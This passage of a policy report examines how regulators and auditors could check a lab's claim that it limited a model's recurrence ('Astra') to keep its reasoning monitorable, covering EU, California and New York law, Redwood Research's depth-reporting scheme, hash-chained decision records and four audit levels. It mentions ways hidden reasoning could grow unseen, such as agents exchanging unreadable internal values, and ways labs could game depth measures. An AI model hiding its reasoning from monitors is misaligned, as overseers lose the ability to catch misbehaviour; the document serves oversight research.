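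MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the final version does not protect whistleblowers or require outside audits. Employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general employment law for protection.

One advantage of the RAISE Act over SB 53 is that it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office could conceivably ask developers to explain changes that make a model harder to monitor, without a new law. But it might not, given that the governor had just insisted on narrower duties.

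The federal government's testing framework doesn't appear to cover design reasons. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That access would let officials test how a model behaves, but not find out why the company designed it that way. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't rule out that it includes questions about design.

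### How the laws cover the five parts of the claim

The table applies each law to a claim like the one about Astra, that a lab limited recurrence to keep a model's reasoning readable.

| Law and document | Description | Benefit | Cost | Timing | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file, for officials on request | Yes, though possibly in very general terms | Only if the developer gives it as a rationale | Not required | A rationale by release, with no date for when it arose | Not required |
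| EU Model Report, for the AI Office | High-level account of the architecture | Evidence about risks and safeguards | Not required | Not required | Not required, since the reasons concern release |
| California's SB 53, mostly public | Not required | Only through summaries of risk assessments | Not required | Only for changes to a framework | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, mostly public, from 2027 | Not required | As in California | Not required | As in California | Not required |
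| US federal testing framework | Unknown | Possibly, from government tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Legislators may find the cost column the easiest to fill, because Annex IV already has suitable wording about trade-offs. Decisiveness is harder, because an official would have to see how people at the company argued about the alternatives.

### Trade secrets and paperwork written for regulators

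Companies object that explaining a design would give away trade secrets, which is a reasonable objection for architecture. If OpenAI found a way to make recurrence work in a large model, a competitor could save a lot of time by learning how many loops the model used and which layers it repeated. Publishing the details could also help the technique spread, as Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued.

Keeping the file confidential addresses most of this concern. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and a company can often explain its reasons without technical details. A statement such as "Performance was still improving when we stopped adding loops" would be valuable evidence of a sacrifice but hardly help a rival. However, everyone else has to trust the regulator to read the file closely and notice if it is misleading. The file could also leak, although developers already accept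 a similar risk when they share information with outside examiners.

The other common objection is that companies will write whatever regulators want to read. If a form has a field for a rationale, someone in the legal department will fill it in, perhaps months after the engineers made the choice. A lab's paperwork could be perfect even if the lab was doing what Comstock did in the census case.

How much this matters depends on whether the threat of a fine changes what companies write. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of labs with a prior safety reason would put it in the file, and that 85% of labs without one would claim it too. Reading the claim would raise an official's confidence that it was true from 50% to only about 53%. If fear of a fine reduced the 85% to 50%, the official's confidence would rise to about 66%. A fine can have that effect only if companies think officials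 might discover the truth, so the AI Office's power to request further information matters more than the form does.

A written rationale also makes it harder for a company to change its explanation later. If OpenAI told the AI Office in 2026 that it had limited loops to save memory, it could not easily tell the public in 2028 that oversight had been the reason all along, at least if the AI Office compared the two statements. But to check whether the first explanation was true, officials would need the experiments and messages from the time of the decision, and Annex XI doesn't require a developer to keep them.

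## Proposals that would make the claims checkable

A lab could voluntarily create this evidence by letting an examiner verify facts about its architectures, recording its reasons before making a decision, and submitting to regular audits. Researchers published detailed proposals for verification and audits in 2026, and the cryptography needed to make the record trustworthy has existed for decades.

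### Redwood Research's reporting scheme

A week after OpenAI released Astra, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should disclose about designs that might hide reasoning. It has three parts:

1. *Architecture reports.* Companies regularly publish how much reasoning their architectures allow without written text, and an outside examiner verifies the information. The suggested measure is opaque serial depth.
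2. *Evidence on monitorability.* Companies publish what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Outside experts see the unredacted results, check the company's description of them, run their own experiments and report to the public. This might happen every six months, and again whenever a new method makes a leading model much deeper.
3. *A policy on trade-offs.* Companies say which architectures they think could greatly increase hidden reasoning, what test results would convince them that such a design is harmless, and how they will weigh performance against monitorability.

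The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood Research argues that public understanding has to keep up with new architectures, and that a company can abandon a design more easily at an early stage. Reports on prototypes would also help outsiders estimate what a lab gave up. If OpenAI had a stronger prototype with many more loops but released Astra with only a few, that would be evidence that it had sacrificed capability.

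Ideally, companies would give a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both measured the same way. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, whose depth outsiders don't know. If OpenAI had instead said that Astra was five times as deep as Gemma 3 1B, Astra's depth would be about 9,800 or 22,500, depending on which of two methods researchers used to count Gemma's. Outsiders could still use the ratio, as long as changing the method affected both models about equally.

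The same calculation can often be arranged in several ways, so a lab could game the measure by using an unusually shallow arrangement for its own model and an ordinary one for the open model. Redwood Research would require the lab to treat both models the same way. It is harder to stop a lab from keeping depth low while hidden reasoning grows elsewhere. For example, AI agents could exchange internal numbers that people can't read, which would barely change the depth figure. Labs would therefore also have to describe how their agents communicate.

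Redwood Research also suggests testing what models can do without written reasoning, after extra training to bring out the ability. If a new design raised scores on this test much more than past trends would predict from the model's general ability, it would look suspicious even if its depth was low. The six-month rule still leaves a loophole, because a lab could develop a deep architecture in a model just below the threshold and scale it up later.

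### Verification without seeing the architecture

Redwood Research says examiners wouldn't have to see a model's architecture. Interviews with employees and a way for them to blow the whistle to the examiner "could be sufficient". An examiner might ask several engineers separately for the model's approximate depth and how they calculated it. The company would show its staff the figure it had reported, and anyone who knew it was false could contact the examiner.

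Relying on employees to report false claims to a private examiner could work well if many of them know the truth and feel safe reporting a lie. If 20 employees know the real figure and each has an independent 10% chance of speaking up when the lab gives a false one, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. If each has only a 1% chance, it falls to 18%. Colleagues' decisions aren't really independent, though, since they may own shares in the same company and fear the same managers. California's SB 53 protects reports to the authorities but not to a private examiner, so a lab would have to waive its confidentiality agreements to allow these reports.

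Interviews are better for checking an architecture than for checking what happened in training. Engineers are unlikely to be wrong about the number of loops, because they write it into the code. They can more easily be wrong about what graders saw, as the accidental breaches showed.

The trade-off policy would be the most useful part of the scheme for judging motive, because a lab would publish it before making later design decisions. Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research compute and how many researchers they devote to architectures that might hide reasoning. A promise to protect readability would be less believable from a lab that put a third of its research into such architectures. But a general policy can't show why a lab made a particular choice.

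### Writing down the reasons before the choice

A dated decision record could fill that gap. Suppose a lab is deciding how many times a new model should run its layers. Before it decides, the team trains small test models and writes down its forecasts for the full model. In this example, all the figures are invented:

| Loops | Expected test score | Expected training cost, relative to one loop | Expected share of misbehaviour a monitor catches |
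|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 2 | 74 | 1.3 | 93% |
| 4 | 77 | 1.9 | 81% |

Below the table, the team writes that it recommends two loops but would recommend four if oversight didn't matter. The second statement is the most valuable part of the file because it bears directly on whether safety decided the choice. The table also shows that the lab should expect to lose three points on the test by using two loops, although it would save some training costs.

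The lab then runs the file through a common hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. The lab publishes the string and keeps the file private.

This works only if the string has two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on cryptographic checks of AI models, calls hiding and binding. Hiding means the string reveals nothing about the file. If the file is short, an outsider could guess its contents and hash each guess to see if it matches, so the lab should add random characters to the file before hashing it. Binding means nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces the same string. The physicist Robert Hooke used a cruder version of this method in the 17th century, when he published his law of springs as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv*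 and explained it later.

The choice of hash function matters because, with a weak one, a fraudster could publish a hash first and fill in the facts later. Kelsey and Kohno (2006) illustrated this with an imaginary newspaper advertisement in which "Nostradamus" publishes a hash made with an older function, MD5, and says that it covers the year's closing share prices. After the year ends, he releases a file that contains the correct prices, followed by a lot of vague prophecy that serves as filler to make the file match the hash. A lab should use a stronger function, and an examiner should distrust a record that contains pages of pointless text.

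Someone other than the lab should vouch for the date. An independent service could timestamp the hash, or a newspaper could print it. Later, the lab gives the file to an examiner, who runs it through the same function and compares the result with the original hash. If they match, the file existed by that date and nobody has changed it since.

That doesn't prove that the file is honest, that the people in charge read it, or that they were still undecided. In the census case, Wilbur Ross had already made up his mind. The lab should therefore register its first entry when somebody proposes the design, and add to it as the discussion develops.

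### Conflicting files and records written for show

A dishonest lab could register three files on the same day, each with a different reason for choosing two loops: to allow oversight, to save money, or to avoid the unstable training that more loops caused. Years later, it could show an examiner whichever file suited it, and the file's hash would match the registered one.

A lab could also register one file and never reveal it. The LessWrong post *a sealed prediction* published the hash of a prediction, and nearly eight years later a reader noted that the text had still not appeared. The reader added that a successful prediction revealed this way would be about as impressive as a lottery win, given how many losing tickets there are.

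A record is much weaker evidence if labs can choose which records to disclose. In the earlier example, finding a dated memo raised an outsider's confidence from 50% to about 92% that the lab had a prior safety reason. If half of the labs without such a reason registered spare files, the same memo would raise that confidence only to about 55%.

A log that the examiner can read in full would mostly solve this problem. *Mandato* (2026) describes one for recording the actions of AI agents, and a lab could use the same method for design decisions. Each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

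hash of entry 3 = H(hash of entry 2, text of entry 3)

If the lab deletes or rewrites entry 2 of a hash-chained log, the hashes of entry 3 and every later entry no longer match. An outside service regularly timestamps the latest hash, so the lab can't secretly rebuild the whole chain. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs predate current AI systems, and that a public one, Certificate Transparency, already exists for website security certificates.

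The lab would have to name a single official log in advance and let the examiner open every entry. The examiner would then see all three conflicting files. The chain can show that no entry is missing from the log, but not that staff logged every decision. If executives settled on an architecture over dinner, the examiner might find no entry for that decision, and should report that.

Staff could also write an entry for show, as officials may have done in the census case. This is harder if they include numbers, because an examiner can't test a bare claim that the team "carefully considered oversight" but can check specific figures. If staff write that they tested four loops, the lab's computing records should show the experiment, and the examiner can compare the forecasts with the results. The examiner can also ask engineers separately what they expected at the time.

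The lab might later change the design without updating the record. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sketches a way to check for this. The developer makes cryptographic fingerprints of the model and its data throughout training, and verifiers sometimes challenge a step. If the record listed two loops but the engineers trained with four, repeating a challenged step with two should give a different result.

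However, engineers who know that an examiner will read their log entries may leave out commercial reasons or discuss them elsewhere, so the examiner would ideally also see ordinary messages from the time. That requires something closer to a full audit.

### Calls for standing audits after the Astra dispute

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in September 2026 that the panic over Astra showed the need for audits required by law. He compared the panic to people arguing online about public companies' finances without audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine labs' architectural decisions and give the government and the public their honest views.

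Ball had an interest in the dispute because OpenAI had hired him to lead a team on its AI policy and internal governance, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June. But he had supported audits before he started there. In *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay from that summer, he proposed that the government certify private auditors, who could pay technical experts more than a government agency can. AI tools might let them audit labs continuously. The government could require certification or reward it, for instance with some protection from lawsuits.

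Ball's plan would regulate the whole lab, partly because regulators would find it hard to examine internal decisions if the rules applied only to individual models. This makes the plan better suited than a test of each new release to checking why a lab made a design choice. Ball accepts the objection that auditors would at first mostly check whether labs followed their own safety frameworks. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and that the labs are currently best placed to try.

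In his September essay, Pachocki also called for "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. A safety bar would limit what a lab could build, but auditors could enforce it without asking why the lab had chosen a design.

Illinois has passed the first law requiring annual third-party audits of large AI models, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. But the auditors will check a developer only against its own published framework, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* warns that auditors can't meaningfully verify vague commitments. If a lab's framework set a specific limit on hidden reasoning, auditors could check the lab against that limit.

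### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan. It defines four levels of assurance, which the last column of the table applies to a lab's claim that it chose a design for alignability. Miles Brundage, who had disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-2, now works at the auditing organisation AVERI, and Ball is one of his many co-authors.

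| Level | Length and estimated cost | Relevant access | What auditors could establish about the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | The model's answers and chain of thought, and written statements from the company | Whether the model's behaviour fits the claim, with the reasons taken on trust |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Decision records, staff interviews and samples of training logs | Whether the available records and staff support the stated reason |
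| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models and continuing access to internal messages about safety | What reasons people discussed, since auditors review major decisions as they happen |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams and short-notice inspections | The same, even if the lab tries to deceive them |

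The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon, and level 4 by late 2027.

Even Level 2 would make a lab's design reasons much easier to check, especially if the lab kept decision records. Its main weakness is that auditors see only samples and assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A lab that claimed a safety motive but withheld its decision records would then lose credibility.

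### Who would pay, appoint and publish

Philanthropists and AI companies currently fund most outside assessments. An auditor who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a regulator-controlled fund. They don't choose between these, but they say that at level 3 the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

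*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and that Brundage said it took no compensation for a recent evaluation of a Google model. That protects its independence, but donations may not cover continuous audits of every leading lab.

Companies usually choose their own assessors too. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, with the power to set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under Ball's plan, a federal agency or council would approve the auditors. A lab might still be able to pick the friendliest approved firm under either arrangement, so it would be safer for the oversight body to assign auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with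 only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, the company's board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. For a design claim, one sentence might be enough: "The records we saw support the company's stated reason, and we found no earlier record that contradicts it." Outsiders would then learn the result without seeing the architecture. Auditors should also be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion over the company's objection, as METR now can at Anthropic.

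### Protecting trade secrets

The risk to trade secrets depends on what the examiner has to see. A hash reveals nothing about a file, and a rough depth figure reveals little about a design. Redwood Research concedes that its scheme would share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it. Decision records are more sensitive, because they describe options a rival might want to try. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most secret material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises.

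In a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a cloud computer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that each side submitted confidential material and software controlled what could run. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their questions or the model's responses.

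A similar enclave could probably run a depth calculator on a closed model's code and release only the result, which would answer much of the trade-secret objection to depth reports. An examiner would still need proof that the code belonged to the model the lab used, and a published hash of the model could help provide it. Software can't determine from a model's code why its engineers chose the design.

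### Whether motive matters

Some supporters of independent testing see little need to examine what labs say about themselves. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article from the verification group Fathom, calls for "an independent crash test of the products themselves", with the government and outside experts deciding what risk is acceptable. The results of such a test wouldn't depend on why a lab made a design choice.

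A monitor also catches the same share of a model's misbehaviour whatever its developers intended. If examiners verified the depth and monitorability of every important model, and a regulator could stop any lab that crossed a limit, learning a lab's motive would probably not change what anyone did.

Motives also take a lot of work to investigate, and when people at a company disagree, there may be no single motive to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised organisations that evaluate frontier AI safety. Reading old messages about loops would leave those people less time to test models.

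This is a strong argument for verifying properties first. The best reply is that tests describe the models that exist, whereas outsiders also need to predict what a lab will do next. Suppose that two labs both stop at two loops, and a new chip then makes extra loops cheap. A lab that set the limit for oversight has an 80% chance of keeping it, and a lab that set it to save money has a 10% chance. An outsider who thinks the two motives are equally likely should put the chance that a lab keeps its limit at 45%. If a decision record raises the outsider's confidence in the oversight motive to 92%, the chance rises to about 74%. (These figures are invented too.)

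Even if examiners crash-test the next model as well, the public has to rely more on the lab's intentions where examiners can't look. By the time of that test, the lab may have spent a fortune on training the model, and may release it even if it is harder to monitor, as OpenAI did with Astra. Examiners also can't watch everything between tests, and Brundage and colleagues point out that small changes, such as switching off a safety feature, can have large consequences and be hard to detect.

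Knowing a lab's motive is still a poor substitute for a binding limit. The people who cared about readability may leave, or competition may make the lab unwilling to keep making sacrifices for it. Motive matters most where a lab is free to change its mind. OpenAI hasn't said how much monitoring ability it would accept losing, and no law sets a limit, so how much hidden reasoning it allows in its next model depends largely on its own priorities.
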